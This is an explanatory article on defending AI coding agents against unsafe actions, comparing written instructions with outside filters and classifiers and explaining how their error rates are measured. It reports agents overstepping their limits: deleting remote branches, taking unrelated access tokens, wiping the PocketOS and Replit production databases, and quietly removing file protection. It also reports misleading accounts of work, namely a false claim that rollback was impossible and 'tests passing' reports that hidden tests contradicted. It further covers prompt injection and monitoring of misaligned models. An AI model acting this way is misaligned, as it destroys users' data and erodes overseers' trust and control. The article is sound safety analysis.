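# Action filters and model instructions as defences against unsafe AI agent actions

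## Instructions inside the model and filters outside it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it run commands on a computer, edit files or call online services. Each action it proposes is a tool call. An agent can delete a file before anyone reads what it wrote, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until somebody acts on it. Developers have two main ways to prevent unsafe actions. They can put instructions in the agent's context about what it may and may not do, or they can place an automated filter between the agent and its tools to allow or block each proposed action.

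The older safeguard is to have a person approve the agent's actions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of those prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stopped paying close attention. On 24 March 2026, the company introduced auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions before they run (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode.

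### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer documentation describes a loop that most agents follow in outline. The model first receives its context, which is all the text available to it in the session: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the agent), descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the conversation so far. It then produces text, tool calls, or both. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments; the model cannot run anything itself. An ordinary program around the model executes the call and adds the result to the context. The model produces its next output from this longer context, and the cycle repeats until a response contains no tool call. When asked to fix some failing tests, for instance, Claude runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that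 they pass. That takes four passes through the loop, and a larger job can take dozens of tool calls.

When the model writes a tool call, nothing happens to the user's files until the program executes it, so there is time to check the call first. The developer's rules, the user's request, file contents and command output all reach the model in one body of text, and the model has to decide from that text which parts to obey.

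A developer can stop an unsafe action before the model proposes it or before the program executes it. A model-level instruction, which acts before the proposal, is any text in the agent's own context that tells it what it may and may not do, such as a line in the system prompt, a rules file in the project folder or a written company policy. An action filter, which acts before execution, is an automated check outside the agent's model that allows or blocks a proposed tool call. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the place where decisions turn into real actions the agent-execution boundary. It describes a well-built system as one that keeps planning and action far enough apart to check, delay or block a bad decision before it has any side effects.

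Anthropic's documentation distinguishes instructions given to the model from rules enforced by the program. *How Claude remembers your project* describes the project rules file, CLAUDE.md, as "context, not enforced configuration", and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially where the rules are vague or contradict each other. The Claude Code program does enforce permission rules, and Anthropic warns that instructions in a prompt or a rules file shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows. Denying an entire tool falls between the two, because the program removes the tool from the context and the model never sees it. Outside enforcement then takes effect before the model has proposed any action to block.

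An agent's run can continue after a filter blocks an action. The agent receives a rejection message instead of the result it expected, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. But the filter can only evaluate the action the agent has proposed. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares agents that have a policy in their context with separate guard models, and notes that the guards filter fixed proposals, while agents that have read the policy can revise their actions.

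### One request, two defences

In one incident from Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch, in the version-control system git, is a separate line of work on a codebase. Developers keep branches on their own machines and on a shared server, the remote, where colleagues may have unfinished work. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, the user may have meant only the local copies, and the deletion was irreversible.

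Suppose the project's rules file had contained the line "never delete remote branches without asking". Claude Code loads that file at the start of the session, so the model already has the rule in its context when it reads the user's request and plans its work. If the instruction works, the model never writes the command to delete the remote branches. It tidies up the local branches instead, or lists the remote candidates and asks about them. This is better for the user because the question comes before any work has gone in the wrong direction. But somebody has to foresee the problem and write the rule, and the model has to give it enough weight, perhaps dozens of tool calls later, on a task whose wording encourages deletion. If the model doesn't, nothing in the context can block the command.

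If the rules file is empty and a filter sits between the model and the command line, the agent still writes the deletion command, but the program checks the command before running it. Filters come in three kinds. A pattern rule matches the text of a command, as in an allowlist or a denylist. A rule against remote deletions would block this one, along with any that the user had plainly ordered. A policy check is a small program that tests a tool call's arguments, and sometimes the state of the system, against a precise rule. Here it might look up who created each branch and refuse the deletion unless the agent did. An action classifier is itself a model, and judges whether the proposed action is safe and authorised, here by comparing the deletion with what the user asked for.

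Pattern rules and classifiers judge calls by signs that only approximate harm. A policy check can be exact if someone can state the rule exactly and the program can work out what the call will do. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests tool calls against a policy in Lean, a formal language for machine-checked proofs. In its runs on the agent benchmark τ²-bench, no call that the policy denied went through. However, it cannot determine the effect of some tools, and the paper gives shell commands as an example. That limit matters for the branches because an agent normally deletes a branch with a shell command, which is much harder to check against a policy than a call to a dedicated "delete branch" tool that takes only a branch name.

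Anthropic writes that auto mode would block this deletion. The company presents the case as an example of what the filter is designed to catch, which is weaker evidence than a replay of the incident with the filter on, but its current rules are consistent with the claim. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, the classifier by default blocks the deletion of a stateful resource (one that holds data or work) if the agent did not create it in the session and the user did not name it. A general request does not lift the block. In an example from Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite shared history, but a message describing that exact action does. A user who wanted the remote branches deleted would have to name them and let the agent try again.

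### Four reasons for an unsafe action

The same deletion could have had other causes, and the cause of an action affects how much each defence can do to prevent it. Anthropic lists four causes: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager action is one that the agent intends as help but that goes beyond what the user authorised. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. The problem persisted in better models, at least in early 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported some increase in "overly agentic behavior" in computer-use settings, though not enough to affect the company's assessment for deployment. Instructions suit this cause fairly well, because the agent is trying to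 serve the user and lacks a clear statement of where its authority ends. Overeager actions are hard to filter, because they look like reasonable problem-solving and involve no hostile reasoning to detect. To catch them, a filter needs some record of what the user authorised, such as the user's messages, which a classifier can read but a pattern rule cannot.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far the effects of its action will reach, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. A bare prohibition does little to prevent this, since the agent believes it is complying. An instruction that supplies the missing fact, or tells the agent to look up the owner first, is more likely to work. A filter helps to the extent that it has information the agent lacked or ignored. For example, before a command that would discard uncommitted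 work, the Claude Code program itself checks the state of the repository and passes the result to the classifier. The boundary between overeagerness and honest mistakes is not sharp. Anthropic counts the deletion of remote branches as overeager, and in the same passage attributes it to a misinterpreted instruction.

In a prompt injection, a third party tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in a file, web page or other material that it reads. A developer can tell the agent to disregard such text, but the model then reads the warning and the attack in the same context and may follow either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested defences that consist only of prompt text and found none that worked on every model in the study. Some models carried out an action after stating that the claim behind it was forged. This was uncommon. In a fully logged re-run,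 the statement and the action appeared in the same response in 25 of 509 executions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not act once they had detected the forgery. For models that act anyway, the paper moves enforcement outside the shared context by using a reference monitor, an established pattern in computer security in which a separate component must approve every access.

A filter is protected from the attack only if the planted text does not reach it. Anthropic therefore removes tool results from its classifier's input. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address the user never mentioned, the classifier receives the attempted action but not the page.

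The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Instructions help least here because they rely on the model whose goals are in doubt. A filter doesn't need the model's cooperation, so it can stop a model that hides its intentions if the resulting action breaks a rule, but it will miss one whose individual actions all look harmless. Anthropic addresses that gap with a separate kind of monitoring that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of intent. When it introduced auto mode, the company wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice. That judgement applied to its own models in spring 2026, and later models need separate evidence.

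A filter can catch an unsafe action whatever its cause, if the action looks wrong from the outside, but how well an instruction works depends heavily on why the agent was about to misbehave. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of those from internal testing.

### Filters that run on written instructions

An action classifier is a language model too, so it needs instructions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a system that sorts tool calls into those to execute, refer to a human, or refuse, and prints the prompt for the system's reviewer. The prompt states that the main agent has already proposed a real tool call, and instructs the reviewer to choose one of the three decisions without rewriting the call. It omits the criteria for these decisions because the developers trained them into the reviewer. For comparison, they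 also tested models without this training, which received the criteria as text.

Administrators configure Anthropic's classifier by describing their trusted servers and forbidden actions in ordinary prose. The classifier also reads the same CLAUDE.md file as the agent, so a line such as "never delete remote branches without asking" would be both an instruction to the agent and a rule for the classifier.

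An agent has a task to finish and weighs an instruction in its context against many other considerations. The classifier only decides whether a call may run, and Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot argue for approval. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier treats that as a reason to block deployment until the user lifts the condition in a later message, even if the agent has concluded that the review took place. Without the classifier, the agent would decide for itself whether the review had happened.

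The classifier's decision is also binding, because the program waits for it before running an action. If Claude Code sends an action to Anthropic's servers for review and gets no verdict, it denies the action. By contrast, if an agent overlooks a line in its instructions, the call runs.

This separation leaves the classifier with less information than the agent. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a real listing or made it up, because it does not see the listing. The classifier can also lose a limit stated earlier in the conversation, because Claude Code condenses the older part of a long session to save space and may drop the message that stated the limit. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the program applies without relying on a model to interpret it.

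## How failure rates are measured

A filter can err by allowing an unsafe action or by blocking an acceptable one, and each kind of error has its own rate.

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe actions allowed}}{\text{all unsafe actions}} \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable actions blocked}}{\text{all acceptable actions}}$$

Many papers call the share of unsafe actions that a filter allows its false-negative rate, and the share of safe actions that it blocks its false-positive rate. Either rate means little without the other, because a filter can reach a false-negative rate of zero by blocking every action, or a false-positive rate of zero by allowing every action.

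Both rates measure how well a filter works, so researchers can't calculate them when a developer relies on instructions instead. To compare the two defences, they count the outcomes of whole tasks.

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{test attacks that end in the forbidden action}}{\text{all test attacks}}$$

$$\text{harmful-outcome rate} = \frac{\text{tasks that end in the harm under test}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

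$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{legitimate tasks completed with the defence on}}{\text{all legitimate tasks}}$$

Utility matters because an agent that refuses every request gets a perfect score of zero on the other two measures. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reran 949 test episodes with a judge model in front of a small local agent. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the judge blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also divides safe outcomes into tasks that the agent finishes without harm and tasks that it declines or pauses before any harm occurs, a distinction that matters to users who need the work done.

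### When unsafe actions are rare

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe. A filter has a miss rate of 15% and a false-block rate of 0.5%, close to the rates Anthropic published for auto mode. It blocks 17 of the unsafe actions and lets three run. It also blocks about 50 of the 9,980 acceptable actions, so only 17 of its roughly 67 blocks, or about one in four, are correct.

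Acceptable actions outnumber unsafe ones by 499 to 1 here, so a small error rate on the large group produces more blocks than a high catch rate on the small one. If $q$ is the share of actions that are unsafe, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-block rate, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{q(1-m)}{q(1-m) + (1-q)f}$$

The next table keeps the filter fixed and varies only the number of unsafe actions.

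| Unsafe actions in 10,000 | Unsafe actions that run | Unsafe actions blocked | Acceptable actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 50 | 3% |
| 20 | 3 | 17 | 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 15 | 85 | 50 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 45 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 750 | 4,250 | 25 | 99% |

A benchmark in which half the actions are unsafe corresponds to the last row. If 99% of a filter's blocks are correct on that benchmark, a quarter or fewer may be correct in everyday use. Overall accuracy is also misleading. With 20 unsafe actions in 10,000, the filter makes 53 errors and is 99.5% accurate. Without the filter, the only errors would be the 20 unsafe actions, and accuracy would rise to 99.8%.

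How much those false blocks matter depends on who handles them. If each block went to a person, three in four alarms would be false, and users who already approve most prompts with little scrutiny would learn to ignore these too. When the block goes back to the agent instead, as in auto mode, a false one typically requires a single retry.

### Actions, episodes and sessions

The example counts actions, but a user cares more about whether a whole session goes wrong. Ray gives the conversion for a simple case. If each of $H$ actions is unsafe with probability $q$, and the filter's errors are independent, then the chance that at least one unsafe action runs is

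$$1 - (1 - qm)^H$$

With the numbers above and a session of 100 actions, this comes to about 3%. The same calculation for false blocks gives 39%, so a vendor could truthfully say that this filter blocks 0.5% of acceptable actions or that it wrongly interrupts 39% of sessions. The chance of a miss is higher when every action is unsafe, as when a hijacked agent keeps trying. It is then $1-(1-m)^H$, so a filter with a 15% miss rate lets at least one of five attempts through 56% of the time.

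Real sessions follow the formula only loosely, because a filter with a blind spot for one kind of action tends to miss it every time, and because an agent changes course after a block. Ray describes two systems that look identical in recordings made without a filter. After a block, one agent stops safely and the other proposes another violation, so a researcher cannot use the recordings to predict how well a filter would protect each system. To test this effect, Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a fairly permissive judge model. The attack succeeded only without the judge in 29 tasks and only with it in 22. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of those 22, but a researcher who counted only the attacks that the judge stopped would overstate its benefit.

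*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested filters on single actions and the best of them on whole tasks. Human annotators took 324 actions proposed by agents that operate a desktop computer and labelled each one as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best filter, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a suitable prompt, gave the right label for 79.9% of them. When it checked the actions of an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45 tasks with a hazard added to the environment, the number of tasks completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15. The mix of actions in the first test partly explains why the filter did better there. It correctly labelled all 49 actions from ordinary runs, but only about half of the 58 from runs with added hazards, which resemble the actions in the full tasks.

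Two studies that both count tasks may still count them differently. Wu and colleagues run each task once, while *V³AST-Bench* (2026) runs each task four times and counts it as compromised if any run does harm. Under that rule, an agent that does harm in 10% of runs would fail about 34% of tasks, if the runs are independent.

The denominator can also leave tasks out. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of the tasks in which it got far enough to meet the danger. It failed earlier in about 40% of tasks, so the figure for all tasks is nearer 30%. Excluding the early failures makes sense, because an agent that cannot log in to a website has not shown that it would behave safely there. *V³AST-Bench* handles the problem by pairing each risky task with a harmless version and dropping the pair if the agent cannot do the harmless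 one.

### The threshold and the ROC curve

Many filters give each action a risk score and block those that reach a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of unsafe actions caught, which is one minus the miss rate, against the false-block rate at every threshold. A perfect filter's curve reaches the top left corner. If a filter cannot tell unsafe actions from acceptable ones, its curve follows the diagonal, where it blocks the same share of both.

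The area under the curve (AUC) condenses this into one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ray scored 23 judge models on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and found AUCs between 0.660 and 0.858. Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 0.813, towards the upper end of that range. When Ray set Gemma's threshold to keep misses very low, the model missed 1% of the unsafe instructions and blocked 78% of the acceptable ones. The test used bare instructions rather than tool calls in context, and only 35 of the 132 were unsafe, so it is more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for ranking the models.

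An AUC doesn't determine how well a filter performs at the threshold a developer will use. Two filters can have the same AUC even though one misses far fewer unsafe actions at low false-block rates, which is the part of the curve that matters when unsafe actions are rare. Ray recommends stating a target for both errors, for example at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks.

Ray also applies a classical result in statistics that any given body of information has a best attainable curve for the trade-off between false blocks and missed unsafe actions, and no way of combining or repackaging the same information can beat it. A filter that also reads the user's messages has more information, so it may reach error rates that no threshold on the command text alone allows. Anthropic's classifier uses a quick first pass, which is instructed to err towards blocking, and a slower second pass,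 which re-examines the actions the first pass flagged. The second pass removes most of the false blocks but lets a few more unsafe actions through.

### Attempts and effects

When a filter blocks an unsafe action, it prevents the harm, but the agent has still attempted the action. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to measure attempts and effects separately. Their simulated bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments to get round the limit. In one set of runs, the bank blocked forbidden transfers and the researchers counted attempts, while in another, the bank let them through and the researchers counted completed violations. When the task required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the first set and completed one in 41% of cases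 in the second.

Yu and colleagues conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the agent's unsafe intentions. Their results cannot support this, because the bank blocked nothing in the runs that produced the 41%. The agent must have acted differently in the two settings. In the paper's example, it responded to the same prompt with one transfer of $2,000 where the bank enforced the limit and two transfers of $1,000 where it did not. The researchers had switched off random sampling, and the agent had not yet encountered any enforcement when it chose its first transfer, so some other difference between the settings probably affected the result. The paper also gives the sample size as 50 in one place and 100 in another. Its two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, are old and small by the standards of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

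The distinction is still worth measuring, but in the same run. A test can log every call that the agent proposes, the filter's decision on it, and the final state of the system. If an agent makes at most one unsafe attempt per task, the rates fit together simply:

$$\text{harmful-outcome rate} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{miss rate on those attempts}$$

Instructions affect how often an agent attempts a forbidden action, and filters affect how many of those attempts get through. A test that records only final harm cannot separate the two effects. For example, an agent that attempts the forbidden action in 80% of tasks, behind a filter that misses 5% of attempts, does harm in 4% of tasks, the same rate as an agent with no filter that makes the attempt in 4% of tasks. Safety in the first case depends almost entirely on the filter, and the agent would become dangerous if somebody switched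 the filter off or the agent found an action that it doesn't cover. With no filter, safety depends on the agent's continued good behaviour.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues score the same runs in two ways. A script checks the final state for damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document, while a judge model reads the whole run and also counts unsafe attempts that failed. Among tasks where the agent reached the point where it could act unsafely, the script found harm in 33% for GPT-4o, and the judge found unsafe behaviour in 66%. For Claude Sonnet 4, both figures were 49%. The gap for GPT-4o includes failed attempts, harms the script could not detect, and errors by the judge.

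### Who decides what was unsafe

All of these rates depend on labels that say which actions or outcomes were unsafe. A program can assign these labels when the harm leaves a definite trace, but errors in the program produce wrong labels. Wu and colleagues revised the automatic scoring of SABER, a benchmark for coding agents, because it had marked some harmless runs as harmful.

Human annotators can judge cases that no script anticipates, but how well they agree depends on what they are judging. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators gave exactly the same score 91.5% of the time for the risk of an agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for its helpfulness. Their labels also depend on what they are shown. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan gave their annotators only what the filter would receive: the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action. This makes the test fair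 to the filter, but both the annotators and the filter could label a harmful action "allowed" if the harm was not visible in that material.

Model judges cost far less than human reviewers, and many benchmarks rely on them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1, on 100 randomly chosen runs by GPT-4o. Two human experts, who agreed 94% of the time, labelled 71.7% of the runs unsafe. The judge labelled 35.9% unsafe and disagreed with the experts on 39.1% of runs. It often treated an error message as evidence that the agent had failed before doing anything unsafe, when the agent had recovered and continued. It also missed runs in which the agent called tools to carry out an unsafe request without saying it would. A judge trained specifically for agent safety labelled too many runs unsafe, at 81.5%.

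Other checks have gone better. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 runs, and the judge model DeepSeek-R1 matched them on 202 of those, or 93.5% of all runs if the six disputed ones are counted as errors. The judge had a written safety criterion for each case, which probably helped. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judge models with human labels on 200 samples and found strong agreement on concrete matters, such as which files an agent had read. The judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which is the judgement that studies of model-level instructions need, because they had to track the agent's actions across a long log.

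Agreement among judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share a blind spot and agree on the wrong answer. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), four judges mostly agreed with one another on more than 85% of cases, and somewhat less often with a mechanical check for dangerous tool calls. A biased judge can still rank two defences correctly if it errs equally on both, but a defence may change how runs look and therefore how often the judge errs. For example, an agent that receives many rejection messages produces the same error signals that misled GPT-4.1.

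Actions are hardest to label when it is unclear whether the user authorised them, even though the facts of the action may be clear. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for review), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. An outside annotator could reasonably label this as authorised or unauthorised. Anthropic took its labels for such cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The employee knew what they had wanted, while an annotator can only guess, but a user who sees the result may also object to something they would have approved in advance.

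### Where the test cases come from

Real traffic is the best source for the false-block rate, because it contains the ordinary work that a filter will interrupt. Anthropic used 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, whose habits may differ from those of other users. This traffic is a poor source for the miss rate, because if only 20 of the 10,000 calls were unsafe, somebody would have to find them, and each one the filter missed would add five percentage points to the measured rate.

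Curated incidents solve the first of these problems because they start from actions that went wrong, but they are few and include only what somebody noticed. Anthropic had 52, so its classifier's published miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine actions, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Developers can generate as many synthetic cases as they like. The same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send data out of the system. The gap shows how much a miss rate depends on the choice of test, but not that synthetic tests are easier in general, because these attempts were a different kind of action from the incidents. Anthropic later added red-teaming, in which outside testers try to break the system; a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers; and an analysis of production sessions.

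Designers of synthetic tests also need a control, because an agent may do harm with no attacker present. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gave agents the same tasks with and without a malicious skill, an add-on package that an agent can load for a particular job. The agents behaved unsafely in some tasks without the malicious skill and more often with it, so the effect of the attack is the difference between the two rates.

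A safe twin helps distinguish a filter or agent that detects harm from one that is merely cautious. The designer copies a dangerous task and changes only the detail that makes it harmful. In Wu and colleagues' version, that detail is the code inside a tool that the agent runs. Because the twin is safe by construction, any block on it is a false block. *SEAM* (2026) uses twins to test agents themselves, on tasks whose harm emerges only when the agent combines facts from different screens. An agent that stops at the dangerous task but completes its twin has detected the harm. An agent that stops at both may be refusing indiscriminately or may be unable to do the task.

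Dangerous twins make up half of such a test, a much larger share than in real use, and designers choose them to be difficult, so the measured harm rates can be very high. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's auto mode with a different agent model and an OpenAI model as the classifier. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks on SABER and 62.7% on their own benchmark of dangerous tasks with hidden harm. The same agent model, run in a different program without any approval step, caused harm in 19.7% and 71.6% of tasks respectively, so most of the difference between the two benchmarks was present without the filter.

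## Instructions in the agent's own context

An instruction works only if the model reads and follows it, and its place in the context affects how much influence it has. A system prompt or rules file is present from the first step, while a rule in the task message arrives with the goal. A policy in a company's document store enters the context only if the agent opens the document, and it then arrives as a tool result. Developers train models to give tool results less weight than the system prompt or the user, as a defence against prompt injection, so a genuine rule in a tool result may also be given less weight.

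When the model writes a tool call, it must still attend to the rule, recognise that the rule covers the action, and put following the rule ahead of finishing the task. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the model follows the rule in about 86% of the cases where it applies.

An agent may attend less to a rule as its context grows and the rule gets further back. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes an agent that learns at the start of a job that its robot arm must avoid an obstacle. By the time the arm gets near the obstacle, tens of thousands of tokens of tool results and camera images have followed that instruction in the context.

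Because rules are general, it is difficult for an agent to recognise when one applies to a specific action. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a finance procedure requires two signatures before a payment, but only the payment tool shows that one is missing. The agent has to connect these two facts to recognise that the payment would break the rule.

The last condition, preference, requires the rule to outweigh everything in the context that favours finishing the task. That often includes the developer's own instructions, since many system prompts tell the agent to keep going until the task is done.

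All three failures produce the same forbidden action, but they need different fixes. A developer can repeat a rule whose influence has weakened, or reword one that the agent didn't recognise as applying to the case. Neither helps much if the agent understood the rule but prioritised the task.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* both draw on posts by the founder, Jer Crane. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task when it met a credential mismatch, which it decided to fix by deleting a storage volume at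 Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds.

Nothing in Railway's infrastructure stopped the deletion. According to Crane, the token allowed every operation in Railway's programming interface, including deletions, and nothing warned him of this when he created it. The interface did not require confirmation. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reported that Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. Some rental firms could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The company already had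 a feature that delayed deletions, but it did not cover those made through the programming interface, which took effect at once. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay for these.

In Railway's own account, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's system carried out the request as it would any other authenticated request. The details of the task, the agent's reason for deleting the volume, the token's original purpose and the rules in force come from what Crane published.

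The evidence for the rules is thinner still, because it comes from the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had done this. The agent quoted a rule against guessing and another against destructive or irreversible git commands that the user had not explicitly requested. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes the deletion as happening despite system-prompt rules against destructive operations in general, but the quoted rule covers only git commands. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, though a sensible reader would see that the reason for the rule applies to it. The agent made the same connection afterwards, when it called the deletion far worse than a force push. It may therefore have failed to recognise beforehand that the rule was relevant, in which case a ban that named databases and cloud storage might have prevented the deletion.

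The reply cannot settle this, although headlines called it a confession. The model wrote it afterwards, from a context that contained the rules, a record of the deletion and a question asking why. Another model could read the same log and write much the same explanation without having deleted anything. "I guessed" is also compatible with several causes. The rules may have lost influence on the agent, the agent may not have thought they covered a volume, or it may have prioritised the repair over the rules. Because the reply quotes the rules, it is reasonable evidence that they were in the context, but it is not good evidence of much else.

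An agent's report on its own work generally needs to be checked against a record. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) treats such reports as claims, not proof. In 11 of 36 steps that OpenAI's Codex CLI carried out with a rules file, it reported the task complete with all tests passing, but fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests passed. Codex's own tests had passed, so the report may have been honest, but it was still a poor guide to the result.

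A July 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit had already raised the same doubt. An agent deleted a production database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. According to Lemkin, the agent then wrongly told him that he could not roll the database back.

### How often agents break rules

Cases like these reach the press because something went wrong, so they don't show how often such failures happen. A useful baseline is how agents respond to a limit they haven't been told about. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent program on 89 command-line tasks, with operating-system restrictions on network access, file changes and privileges. The agents learned of a restriction only when an operation failed. Under the strictest setting, a third of the trials with complete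 records (675 of 2,051) hit at least one block. Success on the 82 tasks that remained solvable fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. The researchers also read 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks and traced nearly all of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the agent could not download it.

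The agents in that test had no rule to break, and their workarounds stayed within the restrictions. But the test shows how strongly these agents lean towards finishing the task, and a written rule has to overcome that tendency.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a small test in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, had a rules file that told it to ask before adding public functions or changing function signatures (the inputs that a function accepts). A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, decided that four of the 11 edits in two tasks required a question. Claude Code asked about the two new functions but changed two signatures without asking. The signatures belonged to functions it had added in the first task, so it may have treated the changes as part of work already approved. With no rules file, it asked about none of the edits. The researchers ran each condition once and call the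 result illustrative.

Lee and colleagues tested the placement of a rule on a larger scale. They built 97 office scenarios in which the agent could not complete the task without breaking a rule, and the user had no power to waive it. In one version the user stated the rule in the request. In the other, the same rule stood in an internal document that the task pointed to. The researchers also ran each task with and without pressure to finish, which consisted of instructions to see the work through and up to six automatic messages that sent the agent back to work when it stopped. Code checked whether the protected item had changed. These are the average violation rates for 12 models with openly available weights:

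| | User states the rule | Rule is in a document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

The averages combine models with very different rates. Without pressure, six models broke the document rule in 50% to 66% of tasks and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. With pressure, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The study included none of the closed models behind products such as Claude Code, and every scenario forced a conflict, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work.

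The study's best evidence is about why agents broke the rules. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read 98 of these runs and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before it acted. These notes are much better evidence than the PocketOS reply, because the agent wrote them before the violation and without being asked to explain itself. The most common justification for overriding the rule was the user's goal. In most of these violations, then, the agent had noticed the rule, and in many it seems to have weighed the rule and chosen to finish the task anyway.

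*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives a worked example of the same pattern. The agent's project instructions contained a policy on protected files. When an edit failed, the agent worked out that the file was read-only, removed the protection, made the edit and never told the user.

Other agents appear not to recognise when a rule applies. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange medical care on a patient's behalf. Agents opened the guide on consent in 76% of runs, but 29% of those runs still included an action without the necessary permission, such as booking care that the patient had not agreed to. A model that missed a permission in a scenario usually missed one again on a repeat run, and each of the seven hardest scenarios contained one permission that almost every agent missed. The misses would be spread more evenly if rules simply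 faded from attention, so this pattern suggests that models do not recognise particular situations as cases of the rule.

Agents also often break ordinary project rules. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked code that agents had submitted to real projects against each project's own rules file. On average, submissions complied with 66.0% of the rules for GitHub Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex, and agents never followed 37.3% of the instructions. Most of the checks were lenient, so true compliance is probably lower. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), the best model met 63.8% of the applicable project policies when it had only the project itself to work from, and the best result rose only to 71.2% when the researchers supplied the policies. Most of these rules concern style and procedure, and an agent may follow a ban on deleting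 data more reliably than a naming convention.

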